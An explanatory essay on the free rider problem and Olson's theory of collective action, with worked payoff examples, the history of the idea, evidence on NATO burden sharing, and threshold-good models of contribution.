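# Free riding and the logic of collective action, from Olson's groups to collectives of platform users

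## Common interests and the free rider

The free rider problem arises wherever people can enjoy a benefit without contributing to it. Each person does better by letting others contribute, but if enough people do so, nobody gets the benefit, even when all of them would rather contribute a share than go without. Economists and political scientists have used the problem to explain why governments need taxes and why consumers seldom have a lobby. The American economist Mancur Olson turned it into a general theory of groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Researchers now apply the same reasoning to users and workers who coordinate to change what an online platform's algorithm does.

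Suppose a thousand farmers grow the same crop and would all gain from a tariff on imports of it. Each can pay $100 to a lobby. Every $100 the lobby receives raises the group's total income by $500, or 50 cents per farmer. If all thousand pay, each receives $500 and is $400 better off after the payment.

A farmer who pays her $100 gets 50 cents of the resulting benefit, and her neighbours get the other $499.50. Paying therefore leaves her $99.50 worse off than not paying, whatever the others do, because their payments bring her the same amount whether or not she pays.

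| Other farmers who pay | Her result if she pays | Her result if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –$99.50 | $0 |
| 200 | $0.50 | $100.00 |
| 500 | $150.50 | $250.00 |
| 999 | $400.00 | $499.50 |

If *k* others pay, a farmer ends with 0.5*k* dollars by keeping her money and 0.5(*k* + 1) – 100 dollars by paying. Keeping it leaves her $99.50 better off, whatever the value of *k*. All thousand farmers face the same payoffs, and if they all act on them, nobody pays and everyone gets nothing, whereas each would have gained $400 if all had paid.

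For these farmers the tariff is a collective good, a benefit that, once provided, reaches everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it. Such a good is non-excludable. Nobody can feasibly raise the price of the crop only for farmers who subscribe to the lobby. For Olson, a good meets this condition if excluding people would be infeasible or too expensive, even if it is physically possible. He also points out that a good is collective only with respect to a particular group. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but not for those who can see it only by buying a ticket for the stands.

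Economists often pair non-excludability with non-rivalry, which means that one person's use of a good leaves as much of it for everyone else. The farmers' difficulty does not depend on non-rivalry. If the lobby wins a higher price per bushel, one more small farm can sell at that price and the others lose practically nothing, so the good is close to non-rival. If the lobby instead wins a fixed sum that the government divides equally among growers, a newcomer reduces everyone else's share, so the good is rival. In both cases, a farmer who paid nothing toward the lobby still benefits.

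A free rider is someone who receives a collective good without contributing to its cost. The lone non-payer who ends with $499.50 is a free rider on 999 neighbours. Her choice is also individually rational, meaning that no available alternative would give the chooser a better result by their own aims. The table counts only money, however. A farmer who would be ashamed not to pay, or who enjoys the meetings, may get something from paying that is worth more than $99.50 to her, which would make paying the rational choice.

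Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* illustrates it with a sale between two people. One owns a car, the other has $5,000, and each would rather have what the other has. Each would most like to end up with both the car and the money. The swap is second best, keeping what they already have is third, and handing over their own property for nothing is worst. Each does better by keeping their property, whatever the other does. So if they choose separately and have no way to enforce a bargain, both will keep what they have, although both would prefer the swap.

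The thousand farmers are in the same position, but because there are so many of them, they lack a defence that a car owner has. The car owner can refuse to hand over the keys until the buyer pays, but farmers who pay can't hold out in this way against farmers who don't. Suppose 201 farmers pay and the rest don't. Each payer gains 50 cents after costs, and each of the 799 others gains $100.50. The payers may well find this unfair, but if they all stopped paying in protest, they would each lose their 50 cents.

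The farmers in the example would gain from a lobby, but that does not give each farmer a reason to pay for one. To infer that it does is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group must hold for its members, or the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the fallacy to the first sentence of Aristotle's *Politics*, which goes from the claim that everyone acts for the sake of some good to the claim that every community exists for the sake of some good.

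### Theories that took group action for granted

When Olson wrote, much of social science rested on this inference, most explicitly the study of pressure groups. Arthur Bentley, whose *The Process of Government* (1908) inspired most later American work on the subject, held that government policy is the balance of the pressures that groups exert, and that larger interests usually defeat narrower ones. He gave the example of a town where a few owners of heavy wagons damage the public roads. Bentley thought the mass of taxpayers were "bound to win" in the end and make the owners fit wider tyres, even if many taxpayers had never heard of the dispute.

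Bentley said little about how such a majority comes to exert pressure. His follower David Truman tried to fill the gap by arguing that hardship and disruption lead people to form associations, and that unorganised groups still restrain the lobbies because politicians know they could organise if provoked. Olson answered with history and with logic. He observed that, on Truman's account, the major British unions should have appeared during the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution, but they appeared in the quieter decades after 1850. This evidence is weak, as Olson partly conceded, because unions were illegal in Britain for part of the earlier period.

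The logical objection is much stronger. Damage to a large group gives the group a reason to organise, but Truman never showed why it gives any single member a reason to contribute. Olson called the inference from the group's reason to the member's "logically fallacious", at least for large groups with economic interests. He compared it to the anarchists' faith that people would unite naturally once the state was gone. If he is right, we should expect the wagon owners, rather than the taxpayers, to win in Bentley's town. The wagon owners are few and each has a lot at stake, while a taxpayer who campaigns for wider tyres gets a tiny fraction of the saving on road repairs.

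Marx's theory of class had the same gap. Marx defined classes by whether their members own productive property, so members of a class share an economic interest, gaining or losing together as wages and prices move. He expected them to act on it. When most workers in rich countries did not, critics such as the sociologist C. Wright Mills concluded that Marx had overrated human rationality and that people were indifferent to politics. Olson argued instead that rational workers would be apathetic. A worker who expects to benefit from a workers' government will benefit whether or not he risked his life to install it, and his own part in the revolution is very unlikely to settle the outcome.

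Olson acknowledged that his argument does not rule out two readings of Marx. Marx may have had in mind an emotional solidarity that overrides self-interest, or a movement of history that does not depend on individual motives at all. Olson thought neither was likely to be the whole of Marx's theory, given how much Marx wrote about selfishness and calculation.

Overlooking free riders was odder in the case of trade unions, because union organisers complained about them all the time. Selig Perlman, in one of the leading theories of the American labour movement, explained the growth of unions by "job consciousness", the belief among manual workers that there are not enough jobs to go round. He saw union control over hiring as a way of sharing out scarce work. But a union wins its wage for every worker it represents, and one member's dues do not noticeably change that wage, so a shared belief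 that jobs are scarce does not explain why any worker joins. Olson thought that unions sought control over hiring mainly because they needed it to get and keep members.

### Forerunners

David Hume described the problem before Olson, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), using the example of a meadow that needs draining. Two neighbours who own it in common can agree to do the work, because each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part. In modern terms, each contribution is pivotal. A thousand owners would not manage it, because they would find such a complicated plan hard to agree on and harder to carry out, "while each seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expence". Hume's remedy was government, whose magistrates have an interest of their own in getting such work done.

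Adam Smith observed that some groups combine more easily than others, and Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), collects the relevant passages from *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith wrote that merchants and tradesmen in towns combine easily because they live close together, that trades with few people do so most readily, and that country people, scattered over long distances, "cannot easily combine together". He did not offer a theory to explain this, but his observations already contain Olson's point about small groups.

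John Stuart Mill came closer to the general form in 1848. He considered a case in which all workers would be better off with a nine-hour day than a ten-hour one, but any one of them would gain by working the tenth hour as long as most others stopped at nine. In that case, he argued, the workers can have the shorter day only if the law forbids the longer one. Vilfredo Pareto later stated the logic in general terms. If everyone refrains from some action, everyone gains, but a single person who goes ahead gains far more than he loses from the slight harm to the community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pareto's passage was buried in a rambling four-volume work and had little or no influence.

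Economists reached the problem differently, by asking what governments should pay for. Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper, "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", gave the mathematical conditions for supplying the best amount of a good that everyone consumes at once. Samuelson traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. One of them, the Swede Knut Wicksell, had remarked that a taxpayer left free to choose would pay nothing for public purposes, because he would not notice the effect of his own payment on public services.

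In *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Desmarais-Tremblay shows that Richard Musgrave was the first to define public goods as both non-rival and non-excludable, in 1969. Textbooks usually credit Samuelson with this definition, but his own, from 1954, rested on non-rivalry. Musgrave had set out the free rider argument in a footnote thirty years before his 1969 definition. If many people share the cost of a service, he wrote, one of them can cut his contribution without noticeably reducing the service or provoking the others to retaliate; if all of them reason this way, the service shrinks. James Buchanan brought the expression "free rider" into public finance in 1964. Olson based his own definition of public goods on the infeasibility of exclusion and cited Musgrave for it.

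### Olson's thesis

Olson argued that any goal the members of a group share is a collective good for that group once somebody achieves it. His argument extended the economics of armies and police forces to lobbies, unions, cartels and social classes.

Olson developed his argument by comparing organisations with markets. Farmers could raise the price of their crop if they all grew less. In a competitive market they don't, because one farm's restraint doesn't change the price and leaves that farm with less to sell. So they turn to the government for a tariff or a price support, which they need a lobby to get. Each farmer then faces the same problem in paying for the lobby, because his contribution has no noticeable effect on its success and leaves him with less money.

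Olson concluded that in a large group, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". He meant this to hold even where every member agrees on the goal and on how to reach it, so better information or more persuasion about the cause would not help. He granted that altruistic or irrational people might behave otherwise, but judged that this seldom matters in practice where economic interests are concerned, which is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

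In his dictionary entry, Olson pointed out that no major country has an organisation that works mainly for consumers and counts most consumers as members, and that the unemployed are not organised for collective action anywhere. Both facts fit his thesis, but they do not isolate free riding as the cause, since the expense of finding and organising millions of people would also keep such groups from forming. The rival view is even harder to check, because when a group fails to organise, a follower of Truman can always reply that its interests were not seriously hurt.

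Olson allowed two exceptions, the first of which is the small group. If only four farmers shared the $500 that each $100 payment brings in, a farmer who paid would get $125 back, so paying would be worthwhile for her even if the other three gave nothing. Olson expected such groups to provide some of the good, though usually less than would be best for them.

The second exception is a group that can use what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual contributed and are separate from the collective good itself. The penalty for not paying taxes is one example, and a rule that only union members may hold a job is another. The thousand farmers could use a milder incentive, such as crop insurance that their lobby sells only to paying members. If the insurance were worth over $99.50 more than its price to each farmer, every farmer would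 do better to pay dues, and the lobby could fund the tariff campaign with the dues of people who had joined for the insurance.

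## Olson's model of how much a group provides

In the farmers' example, every $100 brought in the same $500, so the example showed whether a farmer would pay but not how much of the good the group would get. For most collective goods, each further unit eventually costs more than the last, so members also have to decide how much to provide. Olson's model covers both decisions and explains why three or four people may provide some of a good without outside help, but will normally provide too little.

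### What one member would buy

Olson illustrates his terms with property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. The level of the collective good, T, is the rebate on each unit of assessed property value. The cost of obtaining it, C, rises with T, but the average cost per unit falls at first and then rises. The first unit is expensive because the owners may have to set up an organisation before they get anything, and later units become expensive as resistance to their demands grows.

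The "size" of the group, S_g, is the total assessed value of the owners' property. More generally, it depends both on the number of members and on how much each of them values a unit of the good, so two owners of great estates can form a "larger" group than fifty cottagers. The gain to the whole group is V_g = S_g × T. A member *i* receives V_i, which is the fraction F_i = V_i/V_g of the group's gain. If she pays for the good by herself, her net advantage is

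A_i = V_i – C = F_i × S_g × T – C.

Suppose that F_i and S_g stay constant and that she chooses without regard to how the others will react, an assumption that critics have questioned. She does best at the level where one more unit would add as much to her cost as to her own gain:

F_i × dV_g/dT = dC/dT.

Here dV_g/dT, the rate at which the group's gain rises with T, equals S_g, and dC/dT is the marginal cost. She pays all of the marginal cost but receives only a fraction of the extra gain. If her share is one half, she stops while the group's gain is still rising twice as fast as the cost.

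This condition fixes how much she should buy if she buys any. Because of the start-up cost, she must also check that her total gain exceeds the total cost, V_i > C. Dividing both sides by V_g gives

F_i > C/V_g.

A member's share of the group's gain, F_i, must be larger than the cost divided by that gain. If at least one member meets this condition, Olson sees a "presumption" that the group will get some of the good. The level that would be best for the group satisfies dV_g/dT = dC/dT, which does not include F_i.

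Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla together own property assessed at $1 million. Ann owns 50% of it, Ben 30% and Carla 20%. Let T be the rebate in dollars per $1,000 of assessed value, so that S_g = 1,000, and let the campaign's cost be C = 50 + 100T² dollars. The marginal cost is then 200T.

Ann's best level satisfies 0.5 × 1,000 = 200T, so she wants a rebate of T = 2.5. It costs her $675 and saves her $1,250 in tax, a net gain of $575. She passes the test for acting at all, because the cost is 27% of the group's $2,500 gain, less than her 50% share. Ben and Carla get the same rate of rebate and pay nothing, which leaves Ben $750 better off and Carla $500. Neither will add to Ann's campaign, because at T = 2.5 raising the rebate further costs $500 per unit and would save Ben only $300 and Carla $200. A unit is worth $1,000 to the three together, so the group would do best at T = 5.

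### Too little, and at the largest member's expense

If each of the three had to act alone, Ann would buy 2.5, Ben 1.5 and Carla 1. But Ann's rebate also goes to Ben and Carla. Once she has bought 2.5, they have more than they would have bought for themselves, so they buy nothing and the level stays at 2.5, half of what would be best for the group. The three separate amounts do add up to the best level, 5, but Olson warned against assuming that members will buy that total between them, with each bearing a fair part of the cost, just because their shares sum to one.

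The shortfall depends on the share of the member who gains most. Three equal owners would stop at about 1.67 instead of 2.5, so inequality helps a group provide more. Inequality also puts the burden on the largest member. Ann pays the entire cost for half the benefit and has a smaller net gain than Ben, who has less property. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He used the word to describe a disproportion between benefits and sacrifices, and said no moral conclusion followed from it.

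If 100 owners hold equal shares of the same $1 million of property, the best level for any one of them to buy would be T = 0.05, which would cost her $50.25 and save her 50 cents. So nobody provides anything, although a rebate of 5 would leave the group $2,450 better off.

Small shares alone would cut an owner's purchase to T = 0.05, one-hundredth of the best level, and the $50 start-up cost cuts it to zero. In this example C/V_g never falls below about 0.141, so an owner gains from acting alone only with more than about 14.1% of the property. Seven is therefore the largest group of equal owners in which each has a large enough share.

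Olson admitted that even a very large group could get a little of a good that was cheap enough for one member to buy. He hypothesized that the goods large groups want cost more than one member's small share is worth, but he treated this as an empirical claim rather than something true by definition. The example also assumes that S_g stays at 1,000 as the number of owners grows. If 97 newcomers had instead joined with property of their own, Ann would still have bought 2.5. Much of the later dispute over group size comes from the difference between these two cases.

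Olson concluded that a voluntary group will reach the best level only if its members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they share its benefits. If Ann pays 50 cents of every extra dollar, Ben 30 and Carla 20, all three will want to go on to T = 5. Under any other split, at least one member pays a larger share of the extra cost than she receives of the extra benefit, and she will stop early. Olson's example is a tenant farmer who supplies the labour and fertiliser but keeps only part of the crop. He stops adding fertiliser when its extra cost equals his part of the extra crop, and the landlord skimps on drainage for the same reason.

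Such a rule may still be hard to agree on, because Ben and Carla begin with a free rebate.

| Net gain | Ann | Ben | Carla | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone buys 2.5 | $575 | $750 | $500 | $1,825 |
| They buy 5 and split the whole cost 50:30:20 | $1,225 | $735 | $490 | $2,450 |
| They buy 5, Ann pays for the first 2.5, and they split the rest 50:30:20 | $887.50 | $937.50 | $625 | $2,450 |

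Splitting the whole bill in proportion to benefits would make Ben and Carla slightly worse off than free riding on Ann. Both would gain, however, if Ann first paid more than $50 of the bill herself and the three then split the rest 50:30:20. That $50 is a small part of the $675 she was already paying.

Olson thought Ann could seldom make a credible threat to buy less in order to get better terms, since the member with the largest share suffers most when the level falls. This reasoning includes the rebate Ann would lose but leaves out the money she would save. If she cut the level from 2.5 to 2.4, she would be $1 worse off and Ben $30 worse off, so she would lose very little by carrying out a modest threat. Olson's stronger reason is that a small member can add so little that even a successful bargain may not be worth the large member's trouble.

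The example exaggerates Ann's burden because it treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, however much they have already spent. In a footnote, Olson allowed for income effects, the changes in what people want as they become richer or poorer. A member who has spent heavily on the good values her remaining money more and buys less. Members who get the good free are in effect richer and will usually want more of it. Both effects spread the cost, but in his later dictionary entry Olson still held that the members with the largest demands would tend to bear a disproportionate burden.

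### The test case of military alliances

Olson suggested that the model might explain why large countries seemed to bear so much of the cost of the NATO alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) developed this idea in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* and included income effects. They treated deterrence as a collective good because forces that deter an attack on one ally can often deter an attack on another at little extra cost.

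They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, alike except that Big has twice the population and twice the national income. Suppose Big also spends twice as much on defence. Both countries enjoy the same combined forces, but one more unit of defence protects twice as many people in Big and is worth twice as much there, while it costs either country the same. Big will therefore want more defence or Little will want less, so Big's share of the burden will rise above its share of the income.

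Olson and Zeckhauser allowed an exception for all-out war, when a country may put back into defence all the resources that its allies' help frees up. Britain did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944, even as American mobilisation kept strengthening its side.

To test the model, they ranked 14 NATO members by national product in 1964 and by the percentage of it that each spent on defence. The United States came first on both lists, spending 9.0%, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7%. The rank correlation, which ranges from –1 to 1, was 0.49 and statistically significant at the 5% level. But with so few countries, a single one can change the result substantially. Leaving out the United States lowers the correlation to 0.36, and leaving out Portugal raises it to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-highest defence share, 7.7%, and was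 fighting an independence movement in Angola, which was unrelated to NATO's purposes.

Olson and Zeckhauser's more telling comparison was with NATO's common pipelines and supply depots. The allies paid for these by negotiated percentages, so each paid part of the cost of every addition, as the model requires for efficient provision. For this spending the pattern reversed, and larger countries paid a smaller percentage of their national income (a correlation of –0.54). Because the countries and the alliance were the same, this suggests that the cost-sharing rule caused the reversal. It is not proof, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, most of which were smaller allies.

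Plümper and Neumayer point out in *Free-Riding in Alliances* that large countries have wider military interests, which could also explain the main correlation, between a country's size and its military spending. The United States had troops in 150 countries and most of the world's aircraft carriers, so it would probably spend a larger share of its income on its military than Denmark even if neither belonged to an alliance. The correlation alone cannot separate the effect of these interests from that of free riding.

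The correlation also did not last. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, review a series of tests in which it was significant until about 1966 but almost never from then until 1999. They attribute the change to NATO's strategy. In the early years the alliance relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which covered every member at once. From 1967 it planned a more measured response to an attack, using conventional as well as nuclear forces. Troops on a border protect the country that posts them there more than a distant ally, so each member had a stronger reason to pay for its own troops. Sandler and others call this the joint-product model, because one defence budget produces both collective and national benefits.

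For 1999–2010, Sandler and Shimizu found no significant simple correlation in any year, though it rose to 0.27 in 2010. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found clear evidence for 2011–2017 that small, poor allies were again relying on large, rich ones. They suggest that Russian nationalism, terrorism and civil wars had made defence more of a collective good. This explanation is plausible, but it is circular if researchers infer how collective the benefits are from the same spending pattern they are trying to explain.

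Sandler and Shimizu also tried to measure benefits directly. They compared each ally's share of NATO's military spending with the average of its shares of the alliance's income, population and exposed borders. Some versions also included its share of terrorist attacks. Burdens and benefits stopped matching after about 2002, and by 2010 the United States was paying 70% of that spending. The measure is rough because it gives the components equal weight and counts coastline as exposed border, which credits Canada with about 17% of NATO's benefits.

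Plümper and Neumayer estimated how each smaller ally's military spending grew between 1956 and 1988 in response to growth in American spending, and to Soviet growth where that was faster, rather than comparing levels of spending. They classed an ally as a free rider if its two responses added up to less than one. Most of the smaller allies were free riders by this standard, but the smallest did not free ride more than the rest. Countries close to the Soviet bloc free rode less when Portugal was left out as an outlier. The results are therefore consistent with Olson's broad claim about the largest member, but not with the finer claim that free riding increases as allies get smaller.

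Support for the model is even weaker outside NATO. In *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, Alley (2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's income were free riding. He suggests that the security an alliance provides may not be purely a collective good and that allies may bargain over contributions. Free riding may also vary with the type of military spending. In *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, George and Sandler (2024) found the most free riding in spending on equipment between 1991 and 2022, less in operations and maintenance, and the least in personnel.

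Recent spending does not follow economic size. The allies have agreed to spend 5% of national income on defence and related security by 2035. According to News.at's *Fünf NATO-Mitgliedstaaten erreichen 2026 Fünf-Prozent-Ziel* (2026), NATO expects five countries to reach that target in 2026: Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. None is among the largest economies in the alliance. Four of them border Russia, and Greece has a long rivalry with Turkey. Spending also rose by nearly 20% across Canada and the European allies in 2025, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026).

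Olson and Zeckhauser's model can accommodate these cases. A member's "size" in the model is the value it places on the good, and Olson and Zeckhauser expected a country more worried about the common enemy to pay more than an equally rich ally. Testing the prediction therefore requires a separate measure of how threatened each country feels. Without one, the model fits high spending by a small country as well as it fits low spending.

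### Cournot's oligopoly as a special case

The same reasoning applies to firms that would all gain from a higher price. Any firm still selling gets the higher price, whether or not it cut its own output to help raise it. Olson showed that in this case his condition becomes the one the French mathematician Augustin Cournot derived in the nineteenth century for markets with few sellers.

Let T now stand for the price, S_g for the industry's sales, S_i for the sales of one firm, and F_i = S_i/S_g for the firm's share. Assume for simplicity that producing another unit costs nothing. The firm wants to maximise its revenue, S_i × T, so at the best price

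S_i + T × dS_i/dT = 0.

If the firm expects its rivals to keep their output unchanged, it expects any cut in its own sales to reduce the industry's sales by the same amount, so dS_i = dS_g. Let E be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the industry's sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Then dS_g/dT = –E × S_g/T, and the condition reduces to F_i = E.

Suppose a firm has a quarter of the market and the elasticity of demand is also a quarter. To reduce the industry's sales by 1%, the firm must cut its own by 4%. The price then rises by 4%, so the firm roughly breaks even. With any lower elasticity, it would gain from the cut. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, the elasticity would have to be as low as 1/1,000 before any of them held back output.

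If buyers take 100 – T units at a price of T dollars, a monopolist will charge $50 and earn $2,500. Two equal firms acting independently will end up with a price of about $33 and earn $2,222 between them, and a thousand will end up with a price of ten cents and earn less than $10 altogether. Cournot's firms face no start-up cost, so even a thousand of them keep the price slightly above zero, whereas 100 property owners get no rebate at all.

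Markets also differ from lobbies in how members regard newcomers. An industry can sell only so much at a given price, so a new firm takes sales from the others. Olson called a good that is limited in this way an exclusive collective good. A tax rebate is an inclusive collective good, because its total value grows with the number of people entitled to it, and a newcomer may help pay for the campaign to win it. The same firms can want both kinds of good. They want rivals to leave the industry when they are restricting output, but they welcome every ally when lobbying for a tariff.

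A price agreement usually needs every firm in the industry to join, because a single outsider can expand its output and take the customers the others turn away. Each firm can therefore hold out for better terms. Olson expected less bargaining of this kind in groups that seek inclusive goods, because these groups can normally manage without a few of their members.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

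Economists had long classified markets by whether sellers are numerous enough to ignore one another. Olson adapted this scheme to groups that seek inclusive goods. He classified groups by what a single member can gain and whether others would notice what she does, so a group's size alone does not determine its class.

A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough from the good to provide some of it alone. Ann, Ben and Carla form such a group, and so would seven equal owners. A privileged group can get some of the good without organisation or agreement, though an agreement may increase the amount provided or spread the cost. Success is likely but not certain. Because Ben and Carla would each campaign alone if they had to, all three owners might wait for someone else to act. Olson doubted that everyone in such a group would keep making that mistake forever.

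In an intermediate group, nobody gains enough to act alone, but the members are few enough to notice whether any one of them is helping. In a group of eight equal owners, for example, any two could share the cost of a rebate of T = 1.25 and gain about $53 each, while the other six would gain $156 each without paying. Every owner would like the campaign to go ahead but would prefer two others to run it. If a member stops paying, the cost to the rest rises and they may stop too, and the fear of this may keep her paying. Olson thought theory could not predict whether such a group would get the good, but it would certainly need at least tacit coordination to do so.

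A latent group is so large that no member's contribution noticeably affects the others. If a member contributes nothing, the others have no reason to react, so the fear of losing the good cannot keep her contributing. Olson concluded that such a group would provide nothing without selective incentives. The group is called "latent" because it has a capacity for action that those incentives can bring out.

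Members who cannot get the good alone must also find one another, bargain over shares and perhaps hire staff before they obtain any of it. Olson argued that the minimum cost of organising rises with the number of members, even if the cost per head falls. A group that has already organised for some other purpose avoids much of this cost.

The line between intermediate and latent groups also depends on what people know. If a hundred owners publish a list of contributors, they will notice a missing name that they would otherwise have overlooked. Olson therefore defined noticeability by the information and arrangements a group actually has. The economist Jerome Rothenberg had suggested to him that groups could artificially create much more noticeability. Olson was sceptical, and knew of no organisation that had done much to make one member's efforts more noticeable, apart from improving information.

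## The argument that contributing does not pay, premise by premise

Olson's conclusion that a latent group will provide nothing without selective incentives rests on five premises. For a member deciding whether to contribute to a collective good, they are:

1. Nobody can exclude her from the good if she does not contribute.
2. Her contribution has a negligible effect on how much of the good there is.
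3. Contributing costs her something.
4. She weighs only her own gain.
5. She takes the other members' choices as given.

If all five premises are true, contributing costs her more than it brings her, and she has no other reason to do it. She therefore does better by keeping her money, and so does every other member. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them, and each is false of some groups.

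### Exclusion and cost

The argument requires only that nobody excludes non-payers, even if someone could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tax-funded health care that is free to patients. A hospital could turn away people who had evaded their taxes, but as long as it treats everyone, each taxpayer can gain by evading.

An obvious reply is to exclude people. The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, points out that a government can provide a road or a park with or without an entrance charge. He also describes European villages that kept outsiders off their common pastures and limited how many animals each villager could graze. One Swiss village had used its commons in this way for more than five hundred years without exhausting them. However, some goods, such as a higher crop price, cannot be restricted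 like this. Someone also has to enforce the exclusion, which is itself a service to the whole village.

Contributing nearly always costs time or money, but sometimes very little. If a farmer could get her 50 cents from the tariff campaign by sending a postcard that cost her 30 cents, she should send it. Splitting the bill among everyone who joins can make contributions cheap, but *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* (Hovi, 1986) shows how this can backfire. Suppose a lighthouse costs $10,000, ten fishermen each value it at $3,000, and those who sign up must share the whole cost equally. If all ten sign, each pays only $1,000. But a fisherman who signs alone pays $10,000, and if anyone else has signed, the lighthouse will be built without him, so he does better by not signing, whatever the others do.

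### How much difference one contribution makes

Taylor objects to Olson's talk of "noticeable" contributions. All thousand farmers may notice that one of them has paid $100, and she will still get only 50 cents back. Contributing pays only if her gain from her own contribution exceeds its cost. Taylor sets out a general formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin. If each dollar contributed is worth *r* dollars to a group of *N* people who share the benefit equally, the contributor gets back *r*/*N* dollars for each dollar, so contributing pays only if *r* is greater than *N*. For the farmers, *r* is 5 and *N* is 1,000.

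This formula assumes that every dollar adds the same amount of the good. Some goods are provided all at once or not at all, as when a committee passes a proposal. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses a group whose members can each make one fixed contribution, and which gets the good only if enough of them do. A contribution is pivotal if the group would not have got the good without it. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2014) explains that when a candidate wins an election by one vote, every vote for the winner is pivotal.

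Suppose a group of 101 people needs 51 contributors, and each of the other 100 contributes with probability 0.5, independently of the rest. A member's contribution is pivotal if exactly 50 of the others contribute, which has a probability of

C(100, 50) × 0.5⁵⁰ × 0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 people from 100. If the good is worth *v* to her and contributing costs *c*, she gains on average by contributing if 0.08*v* is greater than *c*. The good must therefore be worth about 12.6 times her cost. If the others contribute with probability 0.4, her chance of being pivotal falls to about 1%, and the good must be worth about 97 times her cost.

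| Probability that each other member contributes | Chance of being pivotal | Contributing pays if the good is worth at least | The same, if contributors get a refund when the good fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0013% | 77,000 times the cost | 1.7 times |
| 0.4 | 1.0% | 97 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 12.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 97 times | 95 times |

In the last column, contributions are refunded if there are too few of them, a rule that Palfrey and Rosenthal also studied. A member who expects failure then risks little by contributing, since she will probably get her money back. The refund hardly helps a member who expects success, because she will probably lose her money on a good she would have got anyway.

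These figures assume that she knows how likely the others are to contribute. If she has no idea, and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then every number of other contributors from 0 to 100 is also equally likely, and her chance of being pivotal is 1/101. Her expected effect is then the same as it would be for a good that grew steadily with each contribution, where hers would supply 1/101 of the total. A threshold therefore gives her a stronger reason to contribute only if she can expect a close result.

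Palfrey and Rosenthal found an equilibrium in which exactly the required number of people contribute, so nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. Each of the 51 contributors would lose the good by dropping out, and the other 50 could add nothing by joining. But the 101 members have no obvious way to settle which 51 will contribute.

If they all contribute with the same probability instead, and the good is worth 20 times the cost of contributing, they are in equilibrium when each has exactly a 5% chance of being pivotal. That happens when the probability of contributing is about 0.45 or 0.55. The group gets the good about one time in six at the lower probability and five times in six at the higher one. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that equilibria of this kind disappear as groups grow. In a group of 1,001 that needs 501 contributors, the chance of being pivotal is at most 2.5%,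 so a good worth 20 times the cost of contributing is no longer valuable enough to sustain such an equilibrium.

Members may not know the threshold either. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that if they have to contribute before they know what the good will cost, the group often gets too little of it in every equilibrium.

A contribution can also have a large effect because of what it connects. In *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?*, Angulo (2026) considers local organisations that run radio relays after an earthquake. If eight relays form a ring, switching one off leaves the other seven connected. If they form a line, switching off one near the middle leaves at most four connected to each other. Suppose each connected relay is worth $1 to every operator. An operator in the ring will then pay up to $1 to stay on the air, and one in the middle of the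 line up to $4. Together, the operators will pay up to $8 for the ring and $20 for the line. Both provide the same service, but operators will pay more for the line because it is easier to break. Even so, as lines get longer, the most that operators will pay approaches only a quarter of the total benefit.

### Tuck's case for contributing to a sufficient set

In *Free Riding* (2008), the political theorist Richard Tuck argued that a contribution can help cause a result without being necessary for it. *Tuck on the Rationality of Voting* (Brennan 2009) illustrates this with an election in which 10,000 people vote for A and 3,999 for B. Any 4,000 of A's votes would have been enough to win. On Tuck's view, 4,000 votes caused the victory, even though other votes could have replaced any of them. Each vote for A had a 40% chance of being among those 4,000, so someone who wants A to win can regard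 voting as an effective way to help A win.

Tuck extended this to goods without a clear threshold, according to Amadae's review, *Richard Tuck, Free Riding*. He compared Olson's reasoning to the ancient paradox of the heap, in which no single stone turns a few stones into a heap, so it seems that adding stones can never make one. But people who build cairns add stones until they judge that there are enough, and Tuck thought members of a group could reasonably treat a joint effort the same way. He traced the idea that one person's effect is negligible to the economists' model of perfect competition, in which each firm is too small to influence the price.

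Brennan answers by distinguishing two kinds of voter. The first wants to help cause A's victory, which gives her a reason to vote, but that reason has to outweigh whatever else she could do with the time. If she values being one of the causes at $50 and an evening of films at $40, she should vote only if her chance of being one is at least 80%. The second wants A to win and does not care who brings it about. If A will win anyway, he achieves his aim just as well by staying at home, where he can also watch television. Brennan adds that an action is not rational just because it succeeds. Staking $100,000 on a one-in-a-million chance of gaining $1 would be foolish, even for someone who won.

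This reply is convincing for anyone who cares only about getting the good. Amadae also points out that Tuck never directly addresses Hardin's version of the argument, in which every contribution makes a difference. A farmer's $100 brings the group $500, but she is still $99.50 worse off. Tuck is right that her effect is not zero, since a thousand contributions with no effect could not add up to a tariff. But the argument holds as long as that effect is worth less to her than her contribution costs.

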